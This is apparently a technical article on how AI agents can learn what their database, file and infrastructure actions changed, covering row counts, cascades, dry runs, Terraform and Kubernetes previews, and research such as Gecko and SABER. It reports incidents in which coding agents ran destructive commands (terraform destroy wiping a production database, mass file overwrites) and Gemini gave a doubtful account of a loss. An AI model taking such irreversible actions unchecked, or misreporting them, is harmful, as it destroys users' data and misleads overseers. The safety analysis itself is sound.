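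The difference between rows matched and rows changed matters most when an update reports zero rows changed. The matching rows may already have been correct, but an agent that takes zero to mean "no such rows" may loosen the condition and try again, changing rows it should have left alone. Returning both numbers, as the MySQL client does, avoids the confusion.

Some MySQL counts don't match the number of rows changed. One kind of statement, which inserts a row or updates it if it already exists, returns 2 when it updates a single row. After a call to a stored procedure, which is a batch of statements saved in the database, the count covers only the last statement. A procedure that deletes thousands of rows and then adds one row to a log would therefore return 1.

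### Asking for the changed rows

PostgreSQL can return the deleted rows themselves. If the agent adds `RETURNING id, name, email` to the customer deletion, it gets those three values for each deleted customer without a separate query. It can then check which customers it deleted, as well as how many.

The main drawback is the length of the result. Forty short lines are easy to read, but hundreds of thousands would not fit in a model's context. A tool could instead save the full list to a file and return the total with a small sample. A random sample would probably be better than the first few rows, since neighbouring rows often have similar histories.

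`RETURNING` doesn't reveal cascades, though. In the PostgreSQL bug report *RETURNING statement in DELETE FROM with REFERENCES*, a user deleted the row with identifier 2 and expected the database to return rows 2 to 7, because a cascade had removed the other five. It returned only row 2. Someone replied that the user had misunderstood `RETURNING`, which covers only the rows that the statement itself deletes. In the customer example, the agent would get the names of 40 customers but nothing about the orders.

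### Counting before and after in one transaction

The agent can find the missing orders by counting them before and after the deletion. It should do this inside a transaction, a group of statements that the database makes permanent together or not at all. Continuing the invented example:

```
BEGIN;
SELECT count(*) FROM orders;                     -- 61,480
DELETE FROM customers WHERE status = 'closed';   -- DELETE 40
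SELECT count(*) FROM orders;                     -- 60,168
ROLLBACK;
```

The difference is 1,312 orders. The deletion isn't permanent yet, so `ROLLBACK` restores every customer and order. If the numbers had looked right, the agent would have run `COMMIT` instead.

This only works if the tool keeps the same database connection open between calls. If it opens a new one each time, the agent has to send the whole sequence at once and decide in advance what result would justify a commit.

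Counting a very large table can be slow, and an open transaction can make other programs wait for the rows it has changed while the model decides what to do. Other users' changes can also distort the result, because each PostgreSQL statement by default reads whatever has been committed before it starts. If customers placed five new orders between the two counts, the loss would look like 1,307 rows instead of 1,312. A stricter transaction setting gives all the statements a consistent view of the data.

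The agent also has to know which tables' rows to count. Foreign keys make this fairly easy. MySQL, for instance, lists them in a system table, so a tool could look up every table that refers to `customers` and count the rows itself. Triggers are harder, since their code can write to tables that have no formal link to the one the agent changed.

A row count can miss a change even when the agent counts the right table. If the designer had chosen `SET NULL` instead of `CASCADE`, the number of orders would be 61,480 both times, but 1,312 of them would no longer show who placed them. To detect this, the agent would have to count the orders without a customer.

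SQLite supports a check that needs less computation. In addition to the ordinary count, it keeps a running total for each connection that includes changes made by triggers and foreign keys, according to SQLite's *Total Number Of Rows Modified*. In the customer example, the ordinary count would be 40 and the running total would rise by 1,352. A tool could subtract the count from that increase and report 1,312 additional changes without scanning any table. The result wouldn't identify the tables affected, but a number that large should prompt an agent to investigate.

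### Cascades that MySQL did not record

Until recently, cascaded changes were hard to find even in MySQL's own records. InnoDB, the component that stores MySQL's data, carried out cascades internally. Oracle, which develops MySQL, acknowledges that the rest of the server had no information about them and that they were missing from the row-by-row version of the binary log, a record of changes that backup servers and auditing tools rely on. Malkowski (2022), in *Table stats in P_S not updated on rows updated via FK constraint*, reported that MySQL's statistics on each table also left out these changes.

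MySQL (2026) moved cascades out of InnoDB in version 9.6, released on 20 January. The binary log now records cascaded changes, and the statistics on deleted rows include them. It is less clear whether the row count returned to a program has changed. The developers of Vitess, a system for running MySQL across many servers, had attributed the incomplete count to cascades happening inside InnoDB. That reason no longer applies, but Oracle's list of changed behaviours mentions only the statistics, so a tool developer would need to test the count.

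Many companies use triggers to record changes, such as deleted orders, in an audit table. An agent could read this table after a deletion to see what was deleted. But MySQL traditionally didn't run triggers for cascaded changes. In an example from Oracle, deleting a parent row also deletes its child row, but the audit table stays empty. An agent that checked the table would conclude that no child rows had been deleted.

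Version 9.7 can run these triggers, but the option is off by default because existing applications may depend on the old behaviour. Running them also adds work for every cascaded row, according to MySQL's *Activate triggers on referencing tables during foreign key CASCADE*. In the customer example, the database would have to run the audit trigger 1,312 times.

### Database tools with limits

Instead of giving an agent a general tool for running SQL, the language of these database statements, a developer can build narrow tools that can't do much damage. Tahler (2025), in *Designing SQL Tools for AI Agents*, recommends this for any tool that changes data. Tahler's example, written for the tool company Arcade, accepts a user's identifier and a payment plan from a fixed list, then runs an update that ends in `LIMIT 1`. However badly the model misunderstands the request, one call can't change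 every customer's plan. (The clause works in MySQL, but PostgreSQL would reject the statement because its updates have no `LIMIT`.)

The tool returns a payment plan, but Tahler shows the tool's inputs and query and not the code that sets the returned plan. If the tool reads the plan back from the database, the agent learns which plan the customer now has. If it repeats the plan the agent requested, the agent gets the same answer even when the identifier is wrong and the update matches no customer. Returning the row count with the old and new plans would show the agent whether the update changed the customer's plan.

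Limits can also hide mistakes. If a condition matches 40 rows and the statement has a limit of one, the database changes one of the 40 and reports a count of 1, which looks correct. Running the statement in full inside a transaction, then rolling it back and returning an error if the count exceeds the limit, would be safer. Even this wouldn't protect the orders in the customer example, since a limit of 50 rows would allow the deletion of 40 customers and everything that depends on them.

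PerSQL's *Propose / apply* describes a database service for agents that estimates how many rows a statement will affect before running it. For a deletion, it counts the rows in the target table that match the condition. In the customer example, the estimate would be 40, which does not include the orders.

### Change records from web APIs

Agents also change records through web APIs, which let programs use online services such as calendars, payment systems and customer databases. These services have no equivalent of the standard row count. Each service's developer decides what to return, which may be only a status code indicating success.

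When a call creates an object, the most important item to return is its identifier, which the agent can use to look up, correct or delete the object. If the call doesn't return one, the agent has to search by name or date and may find an older object that looks the same.

When a call changes something, many services return the object in its new state. This has the same weakness as an editor that shows the new text without a diff. Suppose an agent moves a meeting from 14:00 to 15:00, and the calendar cancels the room booking because another team has the room at 15:00. The returned meeting has the right time and an empty room field. An agent that hadn't read the old version couldn't tell whether there had ever been a room. An invented but more informative response might look like this:

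```
event: evt_481
start: 14:00 -> 15:00
room:  Oak -> none
invitations sent: 12 (4 outside the company)
```

In PostgreSQL 18, a single statement can change a row and return both its old and new values, so the service doesn't need a separate query to save the old ones. Neon's *Enhanced RETURNING with OLD/NEW Values* gives an example in which a shop adds 25 laptops to its existing stock, and the database returns the quantity and price before and after, along with the difference.

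The last line of the meeting record shows that moving the meeting sent 12 messages, four of them to people outside the company. Comparing two versions of the meeting wouldn't show this, and the agent can't take the messages back. If it notices the missing room and moves the meeting back to 14:00, the calendar may send another 12. An agent that knows about the first batch could ask the user before causing a second, or at least mention it in its final message.

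A service can report only the effects it has information about. Other programs may react to the same change minutes after the calendar has responded, such as a travel system that rebooks a train when a meeting moves. Even "sent" may mean only that the calendar has handed the messages to a mail server. A well-designed response would distinguish completed effects from those still in progress.

### The right number of wrong rows

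A row count can be correct and complete even when the agent has changed the wrong records. Suppose the user wanted to delete 40 test accounts that a developer had created in March 2026, but the agent filtered for March 2025, when 40 real customers had signed up. The database returns `DELETE 40`, which matches the request. If none of those customers had placed an order yet, a breakdown by table would show nothing unusual either.

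Here the contents of the rows matter more than their number. If the agent had asked for the names and email addresses of the deleted customers, it would have seen the details of 40 different people instead of test addresses like `test17@example.com`. A sample of three rows would probably have been enough to show this.

An update can also be wrong when the agent selects the right rows. If the agent raises prices by 25% when the user asked for 2.5%, the row count is still correct. An agent that compared the old and new prices with the request would notice the mistake, unless it had misread the request as 25%.

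## Dry runs and previews before a change is made

Tools usually show an agent diffs, file lists and row counts after a change, which is too late for a sent email or a deletion without a backup. A dry run predicts what an action would do while there is still time to cancel it. The prediction's reliability depends on how the tool produces it. A tool can run its normal code with the writes switched off, compute a plan from its records, have a server check a request without saving it, or make the change inside a transaction and roll it back.

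### Switching off the writes

The file-copying program `rsync` has a `--dry-run` option that lists the files it would copy or delete. Agent-First CLI's *Faithful Dry Run*, an anonymous guide for developers of command-line tools, recommends that a dry run execute the tool's normal code and skip only the lines that write to disk, use the network or send messages. A developer who writes a separate simulation instead has to update it whenever the tool changes, and its output will eventually differ from what the tool does.

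This kind of dry run shows the decisions a program makes before it writes, such as which files match a pattern, but it misses problems that only the write would expose. According to the guide, `rsync` may list a file that the real run can't copy, because the permission check happens during the write.

Later steps can also depend on earlier writes. Suppose a script unpacks an archive into a photo folder and then deletes duplicates there. In a dry run, the archive stays packed, so the script finds no duplicates and lists no deletions.

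Some dry runs show only commands. `make -n format` prints the commands that `make format` would run. For the formatter that deletes documentation, the output might be a single line naming a script. The agent would still have to read the script to find the deletions.

Since the same option name can mean different things, Agent-First CLI suggests that tools label their dry runs. The label "syntax" would mean the tool checked only the input, and "state" would mean it also checked the live system. Another field would mark effects the tool can't simulate.

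### Terraform's computed plan

Terraform, a program by the company HashiCorp, manages cloud infrastructure such as servers and databases. The user describes the desired infrastructure in text files, and Terraform keeps a state file that records the objects it manages. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* explains that Terraform reads the current condition of those objects, compares it with the user's files, and proposes actions to make the two match. The plan lists each affected object and ends with a line like this:

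```
Plan: 1 to add, 2 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

A dry run can reveal effects that aren't obvious from the edited text. Some database settings can't be changed on an existing database, so a one-word edit may require Terraform to delete the database and create a new one. Terraform's preview, called a plan, shows the deletion before it happens.

Terraform's plan covers only the objects in its files and its state, so it won't show that another team's website depends on a server Terraform is about to delete. The option `-refresh=false` saves time by skipping the check of the real objects, but HashiCorp warns that it can produce an incomplete or incorrect plan.

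Terraform has an option that makes a plan return exit code 0 if there are no changes, 1 if there is an error and 2 if there are changes, so a harness can detect changes automatically. But most programs use any nonzero exit code to signal failure, so a model might misread the 2 as an error.

### Kubernetes' two kinds of dry run

Kubernetes runs applications on a group of machines called a cluster, and people usually control it through a command-line program, `kubectl`. The original dry run in `kubectl` worked entirely on the user's computer. Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* (2019) explains that this missed the server's validation, including rules that only the server could check, and changes the server makes to a request, such as filling in default values.

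The newer kind of dry run in Kubernetes sends the request to the server, which processes it normally but stops before saving the result. The user gets back the object as the server would have saved it, or the error that the real request would have caused. If part of the process could have side effects and doesn't support dry runs, the server rejects the request. The command `kubectl diff` compares the result with the live object, so an agent doesn't have to search a long description to find a value that the server would alter.

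Some values in the preview, such as unique identifiers and creation times, will differ in the real run. A server-side dry run also starts no programs and doesn't contact external systems, according to the documentation for Knative, a system for running applications on Kubernetes. An agent could therefore get a preview with no errors for an application that crashes as soon as it starts.

According to Kubernetes, the server performs a dry run only if the request contains `dryRun=All`. If an agent writes the request by hand and puts `?dryRun` without the value, the server makes the change. The response looks much the same in both cases, so the agent might not notice. A dry run also requires the same permissions as the real request, so an administrator can't use Kubernetes' permissions to let an agent preview a change but not make it.

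### Making the change and rolling it back

The transaction in the previous section was also a dry run. It deleted 40 customers, counted the missing orders and then ran `ROLLBACK`. This can be the most accurate kind of dry run because the database actually makes the change. Cascades and triggers run on the real data, and the agent can query the result before undoing it.

Some errors still appear only when a change is committed. PostgreSQL, for instance, lets database designers postpone certain checks until the commit, so a transaction that ends in a rollback never runs them. A rollback also can't undo effects outside the database, such as a message a trigger sent to another program.

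In MySQL, previewing a change by running it in a transaction and rolling back can make the change permanent. MySQL automatically commits when it runs certain statements, including one that drops an ordinary table, so an agent that begins a transaction, drops such a table and rolls back will still lose the table. A tool that offers previews by rollback therefore has to refuse these statements.

### Proposing a change and applying it later

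All these previews leave the agent free to skip them, or to preview one command and run another. PerSQL, the database service for agents mentioned earlier, ties the two steps together:

1. The agent calls `propose_mutation` with a statement, such as the deletion of closed customer accounts.
2. The server checks that the statement is valid and estimates how many rows it will affect, without changing anything.
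3. The server returns the statement, the database's plan for executing it, the estimated number of rows, and a token, which is a string of characters that stands for this proposal.
4. The agent, a second agent or a person looks at the estimate.
5. The agent calls `apply_mutation` with the token, and the server runs the stored statement. A second call with the same token fails.

The agent sends only the token in the last step, so it can't alter the statement after someone has approved it. The token works only for the same database and login, and it expires after 10 minutes unless the agent asks for a different period, up to an hour.

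The estimate is the weaker part of this design. It omits cascades, and for some statements, such as one that copies rows from another table, the server returns an empty value instead of a count. The server still issues a valid token in these cases, so an agent can apply a change without any estimate of its size. Refusing the token, or at least returning a warning, would be safer.

### When the preview goes out of date

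An accurate estimate can become wrong before the agent acts on it. Suppose the agent proposes the customer deletion at 10:00 and gets an estimate of 40 rows. At 10:04, a billing program closes 300 overdue accounts. The user approves at 10:06, while the token is still valid, and the database deletes 340 customers. PerSQL's documentation doesn't describe a second count before the statement runs.

An expiry time shortens the period in which this can happen but doesn't detect it. A tool could instead store the identifiers of the 40 matching rows and delete only those. Terraform's saved plans work a bit like this. A user can save a plan to a file and apply it later. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* explains that the file contains Terraform's final decisions about what to do.

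Terraform also checks whether a saved plan is still current. According to an answer in the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, Terraform copies two values from the state into the plan: the lineage, which identifies the series of saved states, and the serial, which increases with each new state. If either value no longer matches the state when someone tries to apply the plan, Terraform refuses. HashiCorp says that HCP Terraform, the hosted version, discards outdated plans automatically and may also discard plans that nobody confirms within a few weeks.

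However, the serial tracks only Terraform's own records, so it stays the same if a colleague changes a server through the cloud provider's website. This is presumably one reason HashiCorp advises people who skip the approval prompt to make sure that nobody can change the infrastructure outside Terraform.

Kubernetes keeps a version number for each object. An agent that replaces an object includes the version it last read, and the server returns a conflict error if the object has changed since. This catches changes from any source, but only to that object. After a conflict error, the agent needs to run the preview again and look at what changed, because the check achieves little if the agent just fetches the new version number and resends its old request.

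### A production database destroyed in February 2026

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026), the engineer Alexey Grigorev describes an incident in which a Terraform preview gave an early warning, but nobody caught the command that did the real damage by reviewing a preview. He was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. To save a few dollars a month, he added the site to the Terraform setup that already managed an online course platform, although Claude had advised him to keep them separate.

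Grigorev had recently changed computers and left Terraform's state file on the old one. He let Claude run `terraform plan` and then `terraform apply`, and noticed a surprisingly long list of resources to create. When he asked about it, Claude said Terraform had no record of any existing infrastructure. He cancelled the command, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

Grigorev asked Claude to find and delete the duplicates using AWS's command-line program. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer. Claude unpacked it, which replaced the current state file with the old one describing the course platform. Claude then said it would use `terraform destroy` because that would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev agreed with the reasoning and didn't intervene.

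The command deleted the platform's database, network, servers and automated backups. The database held two and a half years of students' work, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. AWS staff found a backup that Grigorev couldn't see in his own account and restored it about 24 hours later.

Most of the resources that the first plan proposed to create already existed, but the length of the list alerted Grigorev to a problem. Before the second command, `terraform plan -destroy` would have listed what Terraform was about to delete, including the production database. Grigorev mentions automatic approval in his timeline, which skips the prompt where he could have read that list. His account doesn't establish whether Claude examined a plan before running the command, or whether it would have recognised that the database should be kept.

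Grigorev blames himself for relying too much on the agent. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, Nolan (2026) quotes him as hoping that others will adopt the safeguards he lacked. He no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. Claude can help generate a plan, but Grigorev reviews it and runs the commands himself. He also switched on deletion protection in Terraform and AWS, so a destructive command would now fail even if he misread its plan.

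### Gecko's simulated tools

Many tools have no dry run at all. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gecko*, use language models to simulate such tools, so that an agent can practise a task before it changes anything. Their method works as follows:

1. A planning model writes a series of tool calls.
2. Fixed rules check that each tool exists and that the inputs have the right type. A helper model looks for errors of meaning, such as a company's name where the tool expects its stock symbol.
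3. The helper model writes a plausible tool result, based on the tool's description and a running summary of what the earlier calls would have changed. It then updates the summary.
4. A judge model turns the user's request into a checklist and compares it with the simulated outcome. If something is missing, the planning model gets this feedback and tries again, up to three times in the tests on BFCLv3, a large benchmark of tool use.
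5. Once the judge accepts an attempt, the harness adds its tool calls to the user's message as guidance. The agent then does the task with the real tools.

On BFCLv3, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 76.93% to 84.62% and that of the much newer GPT-5.5 from 75.63% to 81.11%. On τ²-bench, where agents serve airline and shop customers, GPT-4o improved from 54.2% to 60.7% and GPT-5.5 from 85.5% to 87.9%. With GPT-5-mini on the airline tasks, the practice runs almost tripled the number of tokens per task, from about 80,000 to 238,000, while the success rate rose from 57% to 65%.

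The simulation makes several kinds of mistakes. The checks caught every type error but only 63% to 71% of errors of meaning, depending on the helper model. Zhang and colleagues also compared the judge's verdicts with a benchmark's official results. The judge correctly accepted 91.3% of successful attempts when given simulated tool results and 96.7% when given real ones. It correctly rejected 87.5% of failed attempts in both cases.

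If the judge accepts a faulty plan, the agent starts the real task with bad guidance. It may notice from the real tool results that the plan doesn't work, but by then it may have already changed something. If the judge rejects every attempt, the agent goes ahead without guidance. Gecko thus provides advice but doesn't block actions that failed in simulation.

A simulation based on a tool's description can't reliably predict effects that depend on hidden data. If an agent practised deleting the 40 customers, the simulated result would probably confirm the deletion without mentioning their 1,312 linked orders, because a deletion tool's description is unlikely to include them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limit. On τ²-bench, they let the agent read the real database during practice and simulated only the tools that could change it.

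In one ablation, Gecko's previews brought almost no benefit without a separate check against the request and a chance to try again. On a set of multi-step tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 61.0% of the time without Gecko and 72.0% with it. When the researchers removed the judge and accepted any attempt that contained a tool call, the success rate fell to 61.5%, even though the planning model still saw simulated results.

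### Predicting effects from a tool's code

Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, built a prototype that predicts a tool's effects from its code instead of its description. Their main example is a tool whose description says that it writes text to a file. Its code also sends usage statistics over the network. A program analyses the code without running it and produces a synopsis, which in simplified form looks like this:

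```
path    -> may write to the file system
content -> may write to the file system
content -> may write to the network
```

Before each tool call, a policy engine compares the call's synopsis with the user's rules. If the rules forbid network access while the user is working on confidential code, the engine blocks any call that would use the network. The engine is an ordinary program, so this check doesn't depend on the model detecting the conflict.

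The analysis must cover everything the code might do, so it tends to overestimate a tool's side effects. It can show that a tool writes files but not which ones, because the agent supplies the file path only when it calls the tool. A rule that allows changes only in the project folder would then block the tool. To avoid this, Adam and colleagues ask developers to wrap each risky operation in a small sandbox that checks the actual path or web address during the call. The same analysis verifies that every risky operation is wrapped.

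They tested this by replaying recorded sessions with two small Claude models in three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version. In one scenario, the agent publishes a project that contains either ordinary settings or a secret key. Code analysis alone blocked all three harmful versions but also one harmless version. Code analysis and the sandboxes together blocked only the three harmful versions. A conventional sandbox around the whole tool server blocked just one harmful version, along with one harmless version.

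The researchers built these six cases themselves and supplied the right policy for each. The prototype also covers only tools written in Rust, whose strict rules make code easier to analyse. The analysis doesn't cover databases, shell commands or web services, so it has to treat calls to them as broadly risky. For the customer deletion, it could probably warn that the tool may change a database, but not that 1,312 orders would disappear.

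### Asking the user before each change

*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of an agent's steps change nothing. On τ-Bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, only 14% to 18% of steps altered data, for example by cancelling a booking. The paper compares each run with a correct solution and uses a regression to estimate how extra or missing steps affected the odds of success. With Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing step that altered data was associated with 96% lower odds of success, compared with 19% lower odds for each one that only read information.

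This is partly because the benchmark scores runs on the final contents of the database, so an extra cancellation will usually make a run fail, while an extra search can't by itself. The result still supports concentrating checks on the steps that change something.

SABER does this with a second model that examines each proposed tool call. If the call would change data, this model restates it in plain language, with its conditions and intended effects, and asks the user to confirm. SABER also reminds the main model of the relevant rules before such steps and trims old messages from the conversation. The table shows success rates without and with SABER. "Corrected" means the researchers had fixed errors and ambiguities in the benchmark's tasks.

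| Tasks | Qwen3-Thinking | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, original | 49.3% → 63.3% | 45.3% → 62.6% | 51.3% → 56.0% |
| Retail, original | 64.3% → 71.6% | 77.1% → 76.5% | 73.3% → 78.3% |
| Airline, corrected | 58.5% → 78.2% | 78.9% → 82.0% | 72.1% → 80.3% |
| Retail, corrected | 66.9% → 77.7% | 81.4% → 83.0% | 82.3% → 81.0% |

Ten of the 12 comparisons improved and two got slightly worse. (The paper's text gives a gain of 3.1 points for GPT-5 on retail, which doesn't match its table.) In a separate test with Qwen3 on the corrected airline tasks, success rose from 58.0% to 68.7% with confirmations, 68.0% with reminders, and 78.7% with both. On the retail tasks, success was about 80% with either one alone and 77.7% with both.

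Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, played the user in these tests, with instructions describing what the customer wanted. Unlike the model, a real person might tire of confirming and approve the fifth request without reading it. The confirmations may also have helped by giving the agent another chance to learn what the customer wanted.

SABER's preview describes the call, so it can be wrong about the effect. A user who reads "delete the 40 customers with closed accounts" would reasonably agree, and those customers' orders would still disappear. To avoid endless confirmations, Cuadron and colleagues also let the agent's next action after the user's reply run without another check. If the user objects and the agent revises its call badly, the faulty revision can apparently go through. PerSQL's token prevents this second problem because it works only for the proposed statement.

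### Who reads the preview

A preview helps only if someone compares it with what the user wants, and two-step interfaces don't guarantee that anyone will. An agent can call PerSQL's `propose_mutation` and then immediately call `apply_mutation` with the token it received. Terraform treats a saved plan file as approval, so an agent can approve its own plan by creating the file and passing it to `terraform apply`, which then runs without a confirmation prompt even if the plan deletes a database.

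The agent may still be a reasonable first reader of the preview. It can compare hundreds of planned changes with the request in seconds and fix a wrong filter before a person sees it. But if it has misunderstood the request, it will probably misread the preview in the same way. A person is more likely to know that the course database matters, but has less patience for long plans. It would be sensible to have the agent check every preview and to show the user only those with deletions, unexpectedly large counts or effects that the tool couldn't predict.

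Gecko and SABER run their checks automatically, so their results don't show how often an agent would choose an optional dry run. The experiment by Zhong and colleagues offers indirect evidence. Without YoloFS, Claude Code usually ran the destructive commands without checking them first, even when the script was short. Reading a script takes more initiative than adding `--dry-run` to a command, so agents may check more often when a preview is available. In Grigorev's case, Claude did run `terraform plan` before its first change, but most Terraform tutorials include that step, and a model may not do the same with less familiar tools.

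A tool can require the agent to preview a change by refusing to make it without a token from an earlier preview. Requiring this for every write would double the number of calls and produce many unnecessary previews. A harness could limit the requirement to risky tools, such as those labeled "destructive" in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. To ensure that a person has seen the preview, the harness would also have to withhold the token from the agent until the person approves.

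## Error messages and failures that look like success

An action can fail even after an accurate preview, so an agent also needs to know how each action ended. Many tools report only success or failure, which often isn't enough to choose the next step, because that choice depends on what the tool has already changed. The table shows five ways a request to delete 40 temporary files could end, with invented tool results that distinguish them.

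| State | Tool result | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| Done | 40 files deleted | Carry on |
| Done in part | 31 files deleted, 9 still open in another program (names listed) | Deal with the 9 |
| Not done | Nothing deleted: no permission to change this folder | Find out why, or ask the user |
| Nothing to do | No file matched `*.tmp`; the folder contains 212 other files | Check the pattern and the folder |
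| Unknown | Connection lost after the request went out | Look at the folder before trying again |

An agent that mistakes a partly finished job for one that never started will probably run the whole job again. Repeating deletions does little harm, but repeating a job that stopped after 31 of 40 payments might send those 31 twice. A tool that reports "nothing to do" needs to explain why, because an earlier run may have removed the files or the agent may be searching the wrong folder. Sometimes neither the tool nor the agent can tell whether an action took effect. This happens mostly when a remote service's reply gets lost, so reading the tool result more carefully won't resolve it.

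A failure is loud if the tool reports an explicit error, and quiet if the tool returns a normal-looking result that is wrong or incomplete. Even a loud failure can leave the state unclear, because an error flag like the one in the Model Context Protocol marks a call as failed without showing how much it had already changed.

### Exit codes and empty output

Zero means success, but other exit codes vary from program to program, and one code often covers several outcomes. If an agent runs `rm a.tmp b.tmp c.tmp` and the second file doesn't exist, `rm` deletes the other two and returns 1. It also returns 1 if it can't delete any of the three because it lacks permission. `mkdir build` fails if the folder already exists, which may be all the agent wanted, and `git commit` returns 1 if there is nothing to commit.

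Combining commands can hide a failure completely. In a pipeline, where each command passes its output to the next, the shell normally returns only the last command's exit code. This pipeline is supposed to back up a database called `shop` and compress the result:

```
pg_dump shop | gzip > backup.sql.gz
```

If `pg_dump` can't log in to the database, it sends no data to `gzip`, but `gzip` creates a small, valid file anyway and returns 0. The agent still sees the error message from `pg_dump`, unless the command discards error output to keep the result short. An agent that relied on the exit code would believe it had a backup and might go ahead with a deletion it couldn't reverse.

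In the bash shell, the `pipefail` setting makes a pipeline fail if any of its commands fails. A harness could turn it on for every command, but this would cause some false alarms. For example, agents often add `| head` to see only the first ten lines of a long output. `head` stops reading after those lines, so the command before it may end with an error even though nothing is wrong.

Semicolons cause a more dangerous version of the problem. `cd build; rm -rf *` should empty the folder `build`. If that folder doesn't exist, the shell prints an error and deletes the files in the current folder instead. The exit code is still 0, because `rm` succeeded. With `&&` instead of the semicolon, `rm` would run only if `cd` had succeeded.

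Empty output is ambiguous in a similar way. Before deleting a function called `legacy_login`, an agent might check whether any code still uses it:

```
grep -rn "legacy_login" scr/ 2>/dev/null | head -20
```

An agent searches for uses of a function with `grep` but misspells the folder `src` as `scr`, so `grep` searches nothing. `grep` returns 1 if it finds no match and 2 if there is an error, which would distinguish the two cases. But the agent's command discards the error message and pipes the output to `head`, whose exit code of 0 replaces the one from `grep`. The agent gets the same empty result as if the function were unused. A search tool built for agents could return "0 matches in 214 files" when it finds no match and "folder `scr` not found" when the folder doesn't exist.

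### 883 photos renamed to one

A job can also go badly wrong when every command in it succeeds. In the Cursor forum bug report *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, a user describes asking the agent to rename hundreds of photos and leave the other files in the folder alone. The agent wrote a loop that built each new name from parts of the old one, using the bash variable `BASH_REMATCH`. The user's Mac ran zsh instead, which left the variable empty.

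Every photo therefore got the same new name, and each `mv` command overwrote the previous photo. Only one of about 883 photos was left. About 250 other files in the folder were untouched, as the user had asked.

No command failed, because `mv` can replace an existing file and the shell doesn't normally treat an empty variable as an error. A message confirming 883 successful renames would have been accurate. A count of the files would have exposed the damage, because renaming should never change the number of files, and the folder went from roughly 1,133 to 251. With the option `-n`, `mv` doesn't overwrite existing files, so the first photo would have received the wrong name and the other 882 would have kept their old ones.

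### The Gemini CLI file loss

A better-known case from July 2025 involves Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal. The user, Anuraag Gupta, works as a product lead at the security firm Cyware and calls himself a curious product manager rather than a developer, according to Slashdot. He wanted to move the files from some coding experiments into a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project". AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* and a longer retelling in the AI Incident Database give this sequence, based on his account:

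1. Gemini couldn't rename the folder it was working in, so it proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there.
2. It ran `mkdir` to create the folder. The command failed, but Gemini carried on as if the folder existed.
3. It moved the files to the missing folder. The move command took the folder's name as a new name for each file, so each file overwrote the previous one.
4. Only the last file survived.

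When Gupta couldn't find the new folder, Gemini searched for the files several times and then told him they were lost. It attributed the loss to a `mkdir` command that had "likely failed silently".

It seems clear that Gupta lost his files, but the explanation is less certain. According to a commenter in a Hacker News discussion copied by frontpage, he wrote that he had "almost zero knowledge of how the Windows CLI tool actually works" and that AI had helped with the technical analysis. Gemini's message also describes the damage differently. It describes the files as having gone to "an unknown location" and doesn't mention overwriting. A commenter in the forum thread *Another AI fail* argues that this explanation makes no sense.

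The word "silently" is doubtful too. When `mkdir` fails, it normally prints an error and returns a nonzero exit code, on both Windows and Unix. If it failed here, the harness may have dropped the error, which would be a fault in the tool, or the model may have received the error and ignored it, which would be a fault in the model. One participant in the frontpage discussion had seen coding tools fail to pass on whether a terminal command had worked, so a tool fault is at least plausible. Or `mkdir` may have succeeded and something else went wrong. Gemini's apology can't settle this, because a model explaining its mistake has only the text of the session to go on and may produce a plausible story.

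Listing the new folder before moving anything into it would have been a quick way to check that it existed. A stricter move command would also have helped. On Unix-like systems, `mv notes.txt archive/` fails if the folder `archive` doesn't exist. Without the trailing slash, `mv` renames the file to `archive` and returns 0.

### Wrong answers from a broken calculator

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of how often language models overlook quiet failures. They gave five models arithmetic problems along with a calculator's output. In some tests the calculator was broken and returned a number with a wrong digit, the wrong sign, or too many or too few digits. The models often copied the wrong number and invented a justification for it, even on problems they could solve without a calculator.

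Warning the models that the tool could be wrong helped the weaker ones most. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the warning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and GPT-4's from 86% to 89%. In a separate test, the models only had to accept or reject the calculator's answers, half of which were correct. GPT-4 judged at least 91% of the answers correctly under every kind of prompt.

These models are now old, and arithmetic is an easier case because the model can work out the answer itself. An agent can't work out how many orders a customer has placed or which files a folder should contain, so it can only compare the tool result with what it has already seen and what seems plausible.

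### 1,920 trials with one injected fault

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested agents in the middle of longer tasks. The 24 tasks came from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which was also used to test Gecko. They use simulated services, such as a file system, a stock-trading account and a travel agency, that run as ordinary programs and keep track of every change. In some trials, a layer that Kraishan added between the agent and these services caused a single fault. Later calls worked normally, so the agent could usually recover.

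The experiment used six models, one pair each from the Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families. Each pair had a reasoning model, which writes out longer reasoning before it answers, and an ordinary instruct model. Only 1,694 of the 1,920 trials counted, because in the rest the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault.

Another language model judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. It was given the tool call, the result and the agent's next message, but not whether there had been a fault. Kraishan also labelled 92 of the trials by hand, and the model's labels matched on 85.9% of them.

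| Fault | What the agent received | Treated as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Error message | 91.6% |
| Missing tool | Error message | 91.2% |
| Renamed parameter | Error message | 91.2% |
| Corrupted value | Normal-looking but wrong result | 58.8% |
| None | Correct result | 26.8% |

The three loud faults require different responses, such as retrying, finding another tool or rewriting the call, but agents noticed them at similar rates, 91.3% overall. The corrupted results kept the right format, but the layer had changed a number by 20% to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field. Agents could sometimes have caught this from context, such as when a car's fuel level exceeded the size of its tank, but in some trials they explained the inconsistency away.

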